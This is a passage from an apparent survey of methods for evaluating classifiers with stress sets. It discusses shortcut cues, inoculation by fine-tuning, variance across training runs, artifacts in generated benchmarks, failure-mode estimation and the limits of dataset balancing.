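The method finds only the most prominent failure in each class, and someone has to supply the candidate captions. Because it depends on CLIP, it also can't find patterns that CLIP's embedding doesn't represent, which may well include the invisible features in the mislabelled photographs.

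### Is a useful invisible feature an artifact?

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the mislabelling experiment with random target classes on five sets of small medical images. The new models beat chance on all five. They scored 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where it gives 50%. Some of this accuracy may come from leakage from visible features, since Mouton and colleagues didn't use the next-class version.

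They also compared ordinary models with adversarially trained ones, both on the usual test images and on copies with added noise, blur, compression and similar changes.

| Images | Model | Usual test images | Altered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | adversarially trained | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | adversarially trained | 72.6% | 60.9% |

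Non-robust features probably explain much of the ordinary models' advantage on the usual images and much of their sharp drop in performance on the altered ones. The pneumonia X-rays were an exception, because adversarial training didn't give the best result on the altered images.

Non-robust features may mislead standard models even on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unmodified test photographs on which robust models outperform standard ones, and attributes the difference to misleading non-robust features. Because the photographs are real, they would be closer to a usable stress set than perturbed images are. But if they were selected using the standard models' errors, the selection itself would explain part of the difference.

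Mouton and colleagues conclude that whether a classifier should use non-robust features depends on where it will operate. The experiments can't show whether these features are artifacts, because nobody knows what they are. They could be traces of a scanner or a file format, or real signs of disease too fine for a person to see. Someone has to decide whether the task allows them, as with the word "amazing" in film reviews. A laboratory that always uses the same scanner might reasonably accept a feature that helps on its own images, while a company selling the classifier to many hospitals would want to test how it performs when that feature changes.

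## When a failure shows reliance and when it does not

Reliance on the cue is only one of at least four possible explanations for a low score on a stress set. One stress test for negation pairs the premise "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history" with the hypothesis "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true". The added words are a tautology, so the correct label is still entailment. A model that answers "contradiction" may have relied on "not", or it may be unable to infer that a tautology adds nothing. The item may also be faulty, because a careful reader could reasonably call the hypothesis nonsense. Or the strange ending, which every item in the set shares, may cause the error whether or not it contains a negation.

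| Explanation | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| The model relies on the cue | Changing only the cue restores its accuracy, and an irrelevant edit of similar size does not |
| It lacks an ability that the items need | It still fails when the cue is gone, and brief training on similar items doesn't help, although people find them easy |
| The items are faulty | People who haven't seen the labels disagree with them, or with one another |
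| The test set has an artifact or oddity of its own | A few crude rules predict its labels, or the failure disappears on items from another source |

The word-overlap test in the same suite can serve as a control for the strange ending. It adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which is just as odd but has no negation.

Reliance and inability can also occur together. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times and tested every copy on HANS. Some items paired a passive premise, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", with a hypothesis that doesn't follow, such as "The senators helped the managers". The copies got 1% of these right on average, compared with nearly 100% when the hypothesis did follow from the passive sentence. A model that guessed would do about equally well on both kinds, so the errors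 follow the word-overlap cue. But the copies may rely on overlap because they can't interpret a passive. Testing them on passive premises with hypotheses that share few words with the premise would help to show whether that is so.

### Training briefly on the stress items

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to distinguish a missing ability from a gap in the training data. They take a model trained on ordinary data and measure its accuracy on the ordinary test and the stress test. Then they continue its training on a few stress examples, at most 1,000, until its accuracy on ordinary validation data has stopped improving for five passes. Finally, they repeat both tests. They distinguish three outcomes:

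- **The stress score recovers and the original score holds.** The model could learn what the items require, and its original training data probably lacked such examples.
- **Neither score changes.** Liu and colleagues interpret this as a weakness of the model itself.
- **The original score falls.** The stress examples conflict with the ordinary data, perhaps because the labels have different proportions or because one of the datasets contains an artifact.

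They used ESIM and another small network from before BERT to apply the method to five stress tests for natural language inference, which Naik and colleagues had published in 2018. They also tested two reading-comprehension models on Adversarial SQuAD, which adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. The "gap" in the table is the difference between the original score and the stress score before the extra training.

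| Stress set | Change to the items | Gap after extra training | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" after the hypothesis | over 90% closed with 100 examples (ESIM) | held |
| Negation | "and false is not true" after the hypothesis | over 90% closed with 100 examples (ESIM) | held |
| Spelling errors | misspelled words | mostly unchanged | held |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times after the premise | mostly unchanged | held |
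| Numerical reasoning | new pairs about quantities | closed with 100 examples (ESIM) | fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | misleading last sentence | about 60% closed with 400 examples (BiDAF) | fell by about 7% |

The numerical result looks suspiciously good, since a model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that three rules correctly label most of the set. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", the answer is contradiction. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, the answer is neutral, and in all other cases it is entailment. These rules label 6,233 of the 7,596 items correctly, or 82%, compared with a third for guessing. A model that had learned them would score well on this test without doing any arithmetic, and would do worse on ordinary pairs. The reading-comprehension models probably learned a similarly crude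 rule, which was to ignore the last sentence of the passage.

The negation result is evidence against a missing ability, but it doesn't establish that ESIM relied on negation. Models trained on MultiNLI do learn to associate negation with contradiction, and 100 examples may have been enough to weaken that association. But all 100 had the same five-word ending, so ESIM may just have learned to ignore it. Testing the retrained model on natural entailments that contain "never" or "nobody" would show which explanation is right.

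When neither score changes, the problem may be the items rather than the model. Training can't improve accuracy on randomly wrong labels, and it helps about as little when a misspelling destroys the key word of a sentence. In the length test, ESIM's gap started at only 2.5 points, so there was little to recover. Liu and colleagues also reported the best stress score across learning rates, which makes the recoveries look slightly better than they were.

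The third outcome can occur even when the model relies on the cue. If the stress set contains only cue-conflict examples, a model can raise its stress score by reversing its old rule, which lowers its original score. Drawing the extra training examples from all four cells of the grid prevents this. Liu and colleagues warn of a related problem with sets that have very uneven labels, such as an antonym test in which every answer is contradiction.

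*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied the method to statements about tables, using 100 to 300 edited examples. A large RoBERTa improved on the difficult edited items but got worse on the original test sets. It had evidently learned something from the edits that doesn't hold for ordinary items, but the scores alone don't show what.

### Differences between training runs

The 100 BERT models differed only in the starting weights of their last layer and the order of their training examples. They had nearly the same accuracy on MultiNLI, but their accuracy on HANS varied widely. The HANS rows below cover only items where the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Subject-object swaps, such as the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" with the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor", are one type of word-overlap item.

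| Test items | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% | under 0.5 |
| HANS, word overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% | 12 |
| HANS, subject-object swaps only | 0% | 19% | 66% | 17 |
| HANS, subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% | 2 |
| HANS, constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% | 4 |

Someone who trained BERT only once could have concluded that it never detects a subject-object swap, or that it usually does. The subsequence result is much more reliable, because even the best of the 100 runs reached only 14% accuracy.

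Some variation between runs comes from the limited size of the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimated this share by training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but only an estimated 0.21 points would remain on an unlimited test set. For the larger model, an estimated 2.08 of 2.24 points would remain. The HANS differences also seem to be real differences between the models. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the 100 models form two groups, one that uses grammar to some extent and one that treats a sentence much like a bag of words. An average over both groups may not describe any actual model well, so the individual scores are worth reporting too.

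How many runs a claim needs depends on what the claim is about. A statement about one finished classifier needs no retraining, only enough test items. A statement about an architecture or a training method needs several runs, and McCoy and colleagues recommend this without naming a number. For comparing two methods, a standard approximation is

n ≈ 16 (s/d)²,

where *n* is the number of runs of each method, *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *d* is the difference to be detected. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. On the word-overlap items, *s* is 12 points, so detecting a 10-point improvement takes about 23 runs of each method, and detecting a 20-point improvement takes about six. Researchers have to estimate *s* first, and after only five runs the true value could plausibly be almost three times the estimate. Ten runs would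 be a reasonable start for a stress set whose spread nobody knows.

When a language model classifies from a prompt, the prompt is another source of variation. Elazar and colleagues replaced the premises of MultiNLI items with random ones and counted how often a model changed its earlier answer of entailment or contradiction, as it should. GPT-3 did so 92.9% of the time with no worked examples in its prompt, but only 62.0% of the time with three per label, although its ordinary accuracy rose.

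### Artifacts that a generator introduces

Generated test sets often differ from real data in ways their makers didn't intend. In HaluEval QA, six surface features separate accurate from hallucinated answers with an AUC of 0.973, and nearly all of the signal comes from length. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the three features for length and regularity, the AUC fell to 0.544. According to *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT generated the hallucinated answers and a filter selected the difficult ones. The filter evidently left the hallucinated answers much longer than the accurate ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also reports length patterns in HaluEval.

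This artifact can make a detector look better or worse than it is. In TruthfulQA, true answers are slightly longer than false ones, averaging 9.4 words compared with 8.6. A detector that learned from TruthfulQA to trust longer answers would fail on HaluEval, while one that learned the opposite rule elsewhere would do very well. Neither score would show whether the detector can recognize a hallucination.

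Later benchmarks have the same problem. HaluBench took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, and the six features still reach an AUC of 0.971 on those examples. On MedHallu, which pairs conclusions from medical papers with invented ones, the features reach an AUC of 0.821. Length explains less of that result, since word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710.

The inherited artifact casts doubt on *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), which set out to remove such problems. It compared 22 methods of detecting hallucinations, many of which read a language model's activations. It treats HaluBench as a clean benchmark, partly because a baseline that compares the wording of answers does no better than chance on it. Two probes trained on labelled activations reached an AUC of about 0.91 on HaluBench, which the paper counts as real detection. But the baseline doesn't measure length.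 If the 500 HaluBench items were a random sample, about two-thirds came from HaluEval, and the probes could have learned to recognize long answers. On RAGTruth, where experts labelled answers that models had written in ordinary use, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. We would expect this result if the probes had learned length, though RAGTruth may simply be harder. Running the six-feature classifier on the same 500 items would be an easy check.

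Namjoo and colleagues also had to handle faulty generated items when they made their 131 pairs with inverted surface cues. The generator had to write false answers containing negation, and some in the first batch came out true. For example, a model asked to assert the myth that ostriches bury their heads may write that ostriches "don't hide this way". The researchers revised the instructions, which prevented most such errors, and checked every remaining pair against sources. But the instructions also recommended sentences like "Never do ostriches resist burying their heads", which are hard for anyone to follow.

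They therefore also made a control set of 131 factual questions, whose answers the generator wrote without regard to surface cues. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on the full TruthfulQA scored 63.4% on the control set and 26.7% on the inverted set. The awkward sentences could account for part of that difference. But when the classifier was trained on the cleaned TruthfulQA instead, its score on the inverted set rose by 18 points while its score on the control set fell by only two. The awkward sentences can't explain that change, because the test items were the same in both cases.

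#### Did filtering make attacks easier to detect?

AdapT-Bench, the benchmark in Zhou's *Can MLLMs Detect Phishing?* (2025), contains three sets of generated phishing emails aimed at academics. The most carefully filtered set was the easiest to detect, which looks like the reverse of the usual problem with filtering. Zhou calls this a "quality filtering paradox". The table gives the share of attacks each model missed, for some of the models.

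| Model | No fixed template | Four attack templates | Templates and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 70.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 24.1% | 15.6% |
| Grok 3 | 48.8% | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

For the first three models, most of the drop comes with the templates, before any filtering. A fixed template for a fake grant award may well contain phrases that give it away. The filtered set also has a different mix of attacks, with more grant and award notices than the template set (33% vs. 22%) and fewer fake conferences (16% vs. 26%). This could explain some of the remaining difference. Zhou would have to compare emails from the same batch before and after filtering to isolate its effect.

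Accuracy and miss rate add up to 100% in every case, so the test seems to have included only phishing emails. A model that labeled every email as phishing would have had a perfect score. Some of the emails without templates may also be too rough to contain a recognizable attack, and missing those would not be a mistake. The results show that the three sets differ in difficulty, but they are weak evidence that quality filtering is the reason.

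### Why a model may ignore an artifact it could use

A detector could succeed on HaluEval by length alone, but one given the question may have learned something else. Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to a person learning a task from examples that permit cheating. The person has to cheat if the relevant context is missing, but may still learn to do the task properly when everything is available.

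Training favours whatever reduces errors, and a partial-input baseline can reduce them only by using the artifact. In one study on SNLI, a hypothesis-only model reached 70% accuracy, while a model that saw both sentences reached 91%. The second model must have got the extra 21 points from the premise. It could still use the artifact for many of the other items, so the researchers edited premises and checked whether its answers changed. It answered most of the edited items correctly. A bag-of-words classifier given both sentences of the same items got only 16% right, so simple word cues added by the edits can't explain the full model's correct answers.

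In Elazar and colleagues' experiments, the strength of an artifact was a poor guide to whether trained models used it. On SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, a model that saw only the questions scored as high as 98.5%, yet models trained with the passages responded to a change of passage in 97.6% to 99.5% of cases. On MultiNLI, the best hypothesis-only model scored just 61.7%, but models trained on both premise and hypothesis responded to a new premise in only 47% to 82% of cases.

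Their test also has limits. Randomly paired sentences rarely share many words, so a model that relies on word overlap would pass easily. The researchers also had to leave out SNLI, because its captions describe such similar scenes that "neutral" was the right label for only 70% of the random pairs they checked.

### Checking one result

Suppose a team suspects that its classifier, which labels answers as accurate or hallucinated, treats long answers as hallucinated. In this invented example, the classifier scores 92% on an ordinary test and 58% on 400 cue-conflict examples, half of them long accurate answers and half short hallucinated ones. The team makes five checks before attributing the 34-point drop to length.

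1. **Label audit.** Two people label all 400 items without seeing the original labels or the classifier's answers. They find 40 wrong or debatable labels, and the classifier had "failed" 32 of those items. On the other 360 it scores 62%. This step matters most for sets collected from a model's errors.
2. **Human baseline.** Other people answer the 360 items and a sample of ordinary ones. They get 91% and 95% right, so the stress items are somewhat harder but clearly answerable.
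3. **Matched controls.** An editor shortens the accurate answers and lengthens the hallucinated ones without changing whether they are true, and someone else checks the labels again. The classifier now scores 84%.
4. **A cue that should have no effect.** The editor also rewords each of the 360 answers while keeping its length. Accuracy rises from 62% to 65%, so rewriting alone helps a little, perhaps because it removes some oddity of the original items. The fair comparison for length is therefore 84% with 65%, a difference of 19 points.
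5. **Repeated runs.** The team trains the classifier four more times and measures the same difference. The five results are 19, 14, 23, 17 and 22 points, with a mean of 19 and a standard error of 1.6. If the team only wanted to know about the first classifier, it could skip this step.

| Items | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original stress set | 58% |
| After the label audit | 62% |
| Reworded, same length | 65% |
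| Reworded, length no longer misleading | 84% |
| Ordinary test | 92% |

The team can attribute about 19 of the 34 points to length, on items like these. Faulty labels account for about four of the others, and rewording for three. The remaining eight persist even when length is no longer misleading. The human scores suggest that harder content explains some of these eight, and brief extra training on similar items from all four cells could show whether the classifier can learn the rest.

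## Why a stress set does not cover the failures met in use

Suppose the team with the length problem retrains its classifier until it makes no errors on the corrected stress set. This result alone doesn't show that the classifier has no important failure modes left. The team would also need evidence from outside the stress set about how often such items occur in use, whether the test items are a fair sample of them, and whether its methods could have found the other serious failure modes.

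### How often the difficult inputs occur

Let π be the share of cue-conflict examples among the inputs in use. If the classifier's error rate is e_c on these and e_o on everything else, its overall error rate is

E = π e_c + (1 − π) e_o.

The table shows the result for a classifier that errs on 60% of cue-conflict examples and 5% of other inputs.

| Cue-conflict share in use | Points of error from cue-conflict inputs | Overall error rate |
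|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.3 | 5.3% |
| 5% | 3.0 | 7.8% |
| 30% | 18.0 | 21.5% |

The classifier's score on the stress set is the same in all three rows, even though the fault hardly matters in the first row and causes most of the errors in the last. The designer chose how many cue-conflict examples to put in the stress set, so that number can't be used to estimate π.

The training data may also be a poor guide to π. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words are associated with contradictions in crowdsourced inference data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. Entailments containing "never" could therefore be rare in the training set but common in, say, a collection of contracts.

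Filtering can also change the mix of inputs in ways unrelated to how a classifier is used. The hand-written rules used to create VSI-Bench-Debiased removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released the result as a separate test and warned against replacing VSI-Bench with it.

Sometimes the frequencies determine whether a fix is an improvement. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT on the CivilComments data using product of experts, a method that trains the classifier alongside a small model that receives only the cues, so that the classifier learns mainly what the cues can't explain. They did this once with the cues from UNMASK and three times with cues from simpler searches.

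For each of eight identity groups, the UNMASK version was more accurate than the average of the other three versions on non-toxic comments mentioning the group, by 0.1 to 6.1 points, but less accurate on toxic ones, by 0.9 to 5.9 points. Averaged over all 16 combinations, the versions differed by less than 0.6 points. A stress set of harmless comments about minorities would have shown only the improvement. Whether a forum should prefer this version depends on how many of its comments are toxic and which kind of error does more harm there.

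### What 300 correct answers establish

When a classifier makes no errors on a test, the designer can still put an upper limit on its error rate. If the true rate is *p* and the test items are independent random draws, the probability of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The error rate is therefore below about 1%, with 95% confidence. After *n* draws without an error, the upper limit at that confidence is approximately 3/*n*, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 correct answers without an error, and 0.01% requires about 30,000. The 1% limit may not be very reassuring, since a service that handles a million inputs a day could stay within it and still make nearly 10,000 errors daily.

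The calculation assumes independent draws, but items from the same template may be far from independent. Suppose the 300 items come from 12 templates, and the classifier gets either all of a template's items right or all of them wrong. The test then amounts to 12 draws, and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22%.

The items must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the claim is about. In PIDS-Bench, the retrained DeBERTa detector had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on the researchers' own prompts and 31.0% on the public ones. A team that tested it on 300 random prompts by the researchers would probably have seen no false alarms and calculated an upper limit of 1%, which would have been correct for the researchers' prompts but about 30 times too low for the public ones.

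One might object that stress items are harder than ordinary inputs, so a perfect score on them should count for more. This is sometimes true, and there is a condition under which it holds. Let p(x) be the probability of an input *x* in use and q(x) its probability under the procedure that produced the stress set. If some number *k* satisfies

p(x) ≤ k q(x) for every input x,

then the error rate in use is at most *k* times the error rate under the stress procedure. With k = 2, a limit of 1% on the stress set becomes a limit of 2% in use. But a procedure that produces only sentences with negation gives every other sentence a probability of zero. No value of *k* can then satisfy the condition, and a perfect score gives no limit on the overall error rate.

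If a team keeps retraining a classifier until it passes, or drops disputed items after seeing which ones the classifier failed, the absence of errors is partly a result of those decisions. Applying the formula would then require a fresh sample that played no part in them.

### Estimating the chance of a new failure mode

A designer who has found many failures can use them to estimate how much remains to be found. Suppose a generator has produced 200 inputs on which the classifier fails, and people have sorted them into failure modes. Twelve of the modes contain only one failure each. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised during wartime codebreaking, is the number of modes seen exactly once divided by the number of failures observed:

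12 / 200 = 6%.

This is the estimated probability that the next failure will belong to a mode not yet on the list. We can see why by removing each of the 200 failures in turn and checking whether its mode still appears among the other 199. It doesn't in 12 cases, so 6% of the failures would have been new to someone who had seen only the others.

If the classifier fails on 2% of the generator's outputs, and an estimated 6% of those failures come from undiscovered modes, about 0.12% of outputs, or one in 830, should reveal a new failure mode. The 6% estimate is rough. If five modes had two failures each, a standard approximation would put its standard error at about 2.3 percentage points. The estimate also doesn't show how many modes are undiscovered, since the 6% could come from one fairly common mode or a hundred rare ones.

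Software testers use the same estimate in fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it crash. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats fuzzing as a search for species, where a species can be, for example, a path through the program. If few paths have turned up exactly once, the next input is unlikely to reveal a new one. Testers can use this to decide when to stop and to judge roughly how much risk remains when a long campaign has found no crashes.

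The method works less well for classifiers because people have to decide what counts as one failure mode, whereas a computer can record which path a program takes. If a second team treats eight of the twelve single failures as variants of more common modes, its estimate is 4/200, or 2%. Teams should agree on grouping rules before counting, and ideally have two people group the failures independently.

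The estimate also applies only to further draws from the same generator. A language model asked for difficult emails may produce fluent, correctly spelled English every time. After thousands of such emails, nearly every failure might belong to a mode already seen, and the estimate might fall close to zero. It would still not cover scanned letters, mixed languages, or messages typed on a phone. Steering the generator towards the kinds of input that have caused errors before produces more failures but violates the assumption of random draws, so the estimate may no longer hold even for that generator.

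### Cues that the search could not express

Researchers can rarely check how many cues a search has missed, because nobody has a complete list of them. CivilComments is a partial exception, because people have labelled its comments for eight identity groups. UNMASK, which doesn't use these labels, found rules containing words for six of the groups: Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, white and LGBTQ. None of its rules contained words for the other two, "male" and "female".

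The search may have come closer to finding these than that result suggests. One of the ten selected rules concerns racism and sexism, so it relates to gender, but Ravuru and Srivastava counted only rules that name a group. UNMASK also kept only ten of 1,695 proposed patterns. The proposals may have included a rule about men or women that ranked too low to be selected, either because it was similar to other rules or because its association with toxicity was weaker.

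A simpler search, which ranked single words by how strongly they predict toxicity, did worse. It found ten insults and none of the eight groups. A team that had only this list could have built a stress set from it, passed the test, and still not known that its classifier treated the mention of a religion as a sign of toxicity.

Ravuru and Srivastava also repeated the search on MultiNLI with an openly available model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of GPT-4o. The new model's initial proposals included nine of the ten cues on GPT-4o's final list, and a third language model judged that the two final lists of ten cues had eight in common. This agreement is good evidence that the search is repeatable but weaker evidence that it is complete, because both searches used the same 5,000 examples, the same checking model, and the same requirement that every cue be a line of code.

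That requirement excludes many shortcuts, because a program can count words or look for "never" but can't easily decide whether a text is sarcastic or written in a particular author's style. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic, style and hidden semantic patterns among the shortcuts that UNMASK can't detect. This makes it hard to interpret a search that finds nothing, as happened with the instruction-following part of RewardBench2. They acknowledge that this part may have no surface cues, or may have cues that their rules can't express.

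A more flexible search can find shortcuts that a simpler test missed. When Brown and colleagues first ran Qwen2-7B without images, it scored about the same on MMStar and on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so the two benchmarks looked equally free of shortcuts. Training the model on the benchmarks' text then raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. Brown and colleagues call even the trained model's score a lower bound, because a stronger model might find more shortcuts.

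### Could a test cover every cue?

A designer could try to avoid these omissions by testing every feature that correlates with a label. Gardner and colleagues take the strict view that no single word should carry any information about the label. Under this view, even a weak correlation is a possible shortcut, so the designer would need to test it.

Gardner and colleagues found evidence that weak correlations affect models by giving trained models one-word inputs. They compared the predictions for words strongly associated with a label and words that were not. A model trained on SNLI gave a label a probability 8 to 15 points higher, depending on the label, when the word was strongly associated with it. For a model trained on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset, the difference was 2 points. Many of the words were ordinary, such as "for", "to" and "near", and nobody would think to put them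 in a stress set. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unlike anything a classifier meets in use, so the effect in full sentences could be smaller.

The number of cues would itself be a problem. SNLI has a vocabulary of about 28,000 words and three labels, which gives about 84,000 combinations of word and label. One sentence can cover many of these, so a designer might try balancing, which means finding a set in which every word occurs equally often with every label.

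#### Balancing words leaves pairs of words

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show with a tiny example that balancing single words is not enough.

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorize that "very good" is positive, and it will then misread "not very good". To prevent this, the designer would have to balance pairs of words, then groups of three, and so on.

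Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, found the same problem in real data. In SNLI's training set, for example, 2,368 examples with the word "nobody" are contradictions and 13 are not. Instead of removing or adding examples, they gave each one a weight qᵢ, chosen so that for every word *j* and label *y*

Σᵢ qᵢ · 1{word j is in example i, and its label is y} / Σᵢ qᵢ · 1{word j is in example i}

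would come as close as possible to 1 divided by the number of labels. The 13 unusual "nobody" examples thus count for much more in training. The procedure covered every word that occurred at least 100 times and had at least one example with each label. It reduced the overall imbalance in SNLI and in two datasets of questions, QNLI and QQP, but not in MultiNLI.

They trained RoBERTa on the reweighted data and compared its accuracy on test examples where a word occurred with its usual label and examples where it occurred with a different one. The accuracy gap shrank somewhat, but there was still strong evidence of it. Models without pretraining also showed the gap, so pretraining can't explain all of the remaining bias. The reweighting had *strengthened* the association between labels and pairs of adjacent words. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the models may have relearned the old correlations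 through these pairs, and conclude that changing the data alone won't solve the problem.

Wrong labels might be a simpler explanation for part of the remaining difference. They are concentrated among unusual examples for the same reason that they are concentrated among a model's errors. If just over half a percent of the "nobody" contradictions had been mislabelled by accident, that would account for all 13 exceptions, and a model that labelled such items correctly would appear biased. Reweighting also can't add variety, because it only makes the same 13 examples count more.

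Editing examples can also fail to remove a dataset's correlations between single words and labels. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong independence assumptions, edits remove these correlations if editing each feature changes the label about half the time. They checked this on edited questions from BoolQ, a reading-comprehension dataset, and edited IMDB film reviews. In BoolQ the label changed 43% of the time for a typical word, and most of the correlations disappeared. In the film reviews the label changed every time, and the correlations stayed about as strong as before. This makes sense if an editor makes a review negative by replacing "amazing" with "awful", since the new word predicts the new label just as well as the old word predicted the old one.

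#### Balancing everything leaves nothing to test

If balancing continues up to combinations as long as the longest text, every text must occur equally often with every label. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that a model could learn nothing from such data. If the data were used as a test set, every classifier would get the same score as random guessing. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing could remove the shortcuts and preserve the task.

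They also doubt that designers should look for it. People constantly rely on what is usually true, for example that an elephant is taller than a zebra, or that someone who receives a gift is pleased. Tiny elephants and unwelcome gifts exist, but when a text doesn't mention them, it is sensible to assume the usual case. A model trained on data balanced to remove such patterns would lose a useful ability.

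This argument is mainly about training data and has less force against a test. Balancing a test doesn't remove knowledge from a trained classifier, but it does change how to read the score. If half the elephants in a test are smaller than the zebras, a classifier that sensibly relies on elephants being larger will do badly on the test and still be right nearly every time in use. Its failures would show that it relies on a correlation, but they wouldn't be a reason to change it.

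Schwartz and Stanovsky's history of filtered benchmarks is less convincing evidence that balancing fails. Accuracy rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande within a year or two of their release. They regard this as an arms race in which larger models find ever subtler correlations. The larger models may also have become better at commonsense questions, and the scores alone can't separate these explanations. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some correlations and can improve performance on new data. They recommend that models also learn to abstain or ask for more information when the context is insufficient.

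#### Choosing which correlations matter

A different reply is that a list of correlations is the wrong starting point. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses restaurant reviews with three parts: a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". Suppose that reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, and that the four combinations of food and sentiment have these probabilities:

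P(pizza, positive) = P(sushi, negative) = (1 + α)/4

P(pizza, negative) = P(sushi, positive) = (1 − α)/4.

With α = 0.4, 70% of the pizza reviews are positive, so the word "pizza" predicts the label. But changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a review doesn't change whether the review is positive. The correlation is likely to fail wherever customers have different tastes.

A word can also affect the label without predicting it by itself. For example, half the positive reviews might say "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", while the negative ones are split evenly between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Changing either the verb or the adjective then reverses the sentiment, but neither one alone predicts it. A search for correlations between single words and labels would find nothing, although a classifier that ignored negation would be wrong half the time.

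In this small grammar, all the correlations vanish only if α = 0 and both kinds of review are split exactly evenly. In a real language, far more such conditions would have to hold, so nearly every word will correlate with some label. Eisenstein concludes that someone who knows the task has to pick out the correlations that could make a classifier fail in use. The best candidates are features that predict the label without affecting it, such as the names of the actors in a film review.

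*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that the label in language tasks does depend to some extent on many features. Negation seems a clear example. A classifier should neither ignore such a feature nor rely on it alone, so a test has to check whether the classifier responds to it correctly in different contexts. A list of those contexts is unlikely to be complete. Knowledge of the task can make a stress set more relevant, but the set still can't prove that a classifier has no failure modes.

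### Whether gains on stress sets carry over

A stress set might still help predict performance on new data. If classifiers that improve on the set also improve on new data from other sources, a team could rely on the score without claiming that the set is complete.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) is the best-known large comparison from image research. It covers 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as added noise or simulated weather, and others came from natural differences between collections of photographs. Models that were more robust to the synthetic changes were often little or no more robust to the natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases but left most of the gap in accuracy. These results may not apply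 directly to the tests discussed here, because noise and simulated weather are not cue-conflict examples.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) provide more direct evidence. They used several methods to retrain BERT to rely less on cues in MultiNLI, then tested the retrained models on HANS and SNLI and, without further training, on film reviews (SST-2) and news topic classification (AG News). The figures are averages over three training runs.

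| Training method | HANS | SNLI | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4% | 80.1% | 81.2% | 66.8% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 80.2% | 82.0% | 61.0% |
| Product of experts, with rare combinations of cue and label weighted more | 65.0% | 80.0% | 81.4% | 61.1% |
| Penalty on the use of negation (SCER) | 59.6% | 80.3% | 80.8% | 63.9% |
| Second round of training with extra weight on errors | 58.2% | 75.4% | 83.2% | 54.2% |

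The first three retraining methods gained between 7 and 13 points on HANS and changed SNLI accuracy by less than half a point. The AG News scores fell, but they varied so much between runs that the drops may be due to chance. On this evidence, a large gain on a stress set predicts almost nothing about accuracy on the other datasets.

The SNLI scores may have stayed flat even if the model came to rely less on artifacts, as the researchers wanted. SNLI contains some of the same artifacts as MultiNLI, so a model that stops using them may lose accuracy on the examples where they help and gain it where they mislead, leaving the average unchanged. Comparing the cue-conflict part of SNLI with the rest, before and after retraining, would be more informative.

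Changing the model had a broader effect. With ordinary training, RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS and 84.3% on SNLI, well above BERT on both. This fits the exception in the image study, since RoBERTa's main advantage over BERT is more extensive pretraining. But on CivilComments, RoBERTa's accuracy on the worst combination of identity group and label was 55.7%, below BERT's 59.0%. A model that relies less on word overlap may therefore be more likely to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity.

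The best method also differed between tasks. Retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced groups worked best on CivilComments, raising the worst-group score to 71.8%, but it did not help with natural language inference. The weighted product of experts, which was best on HANS, reached 64.7% on CivilComments. A team can't assume that a method chosen on one stress set will handle a different cue.

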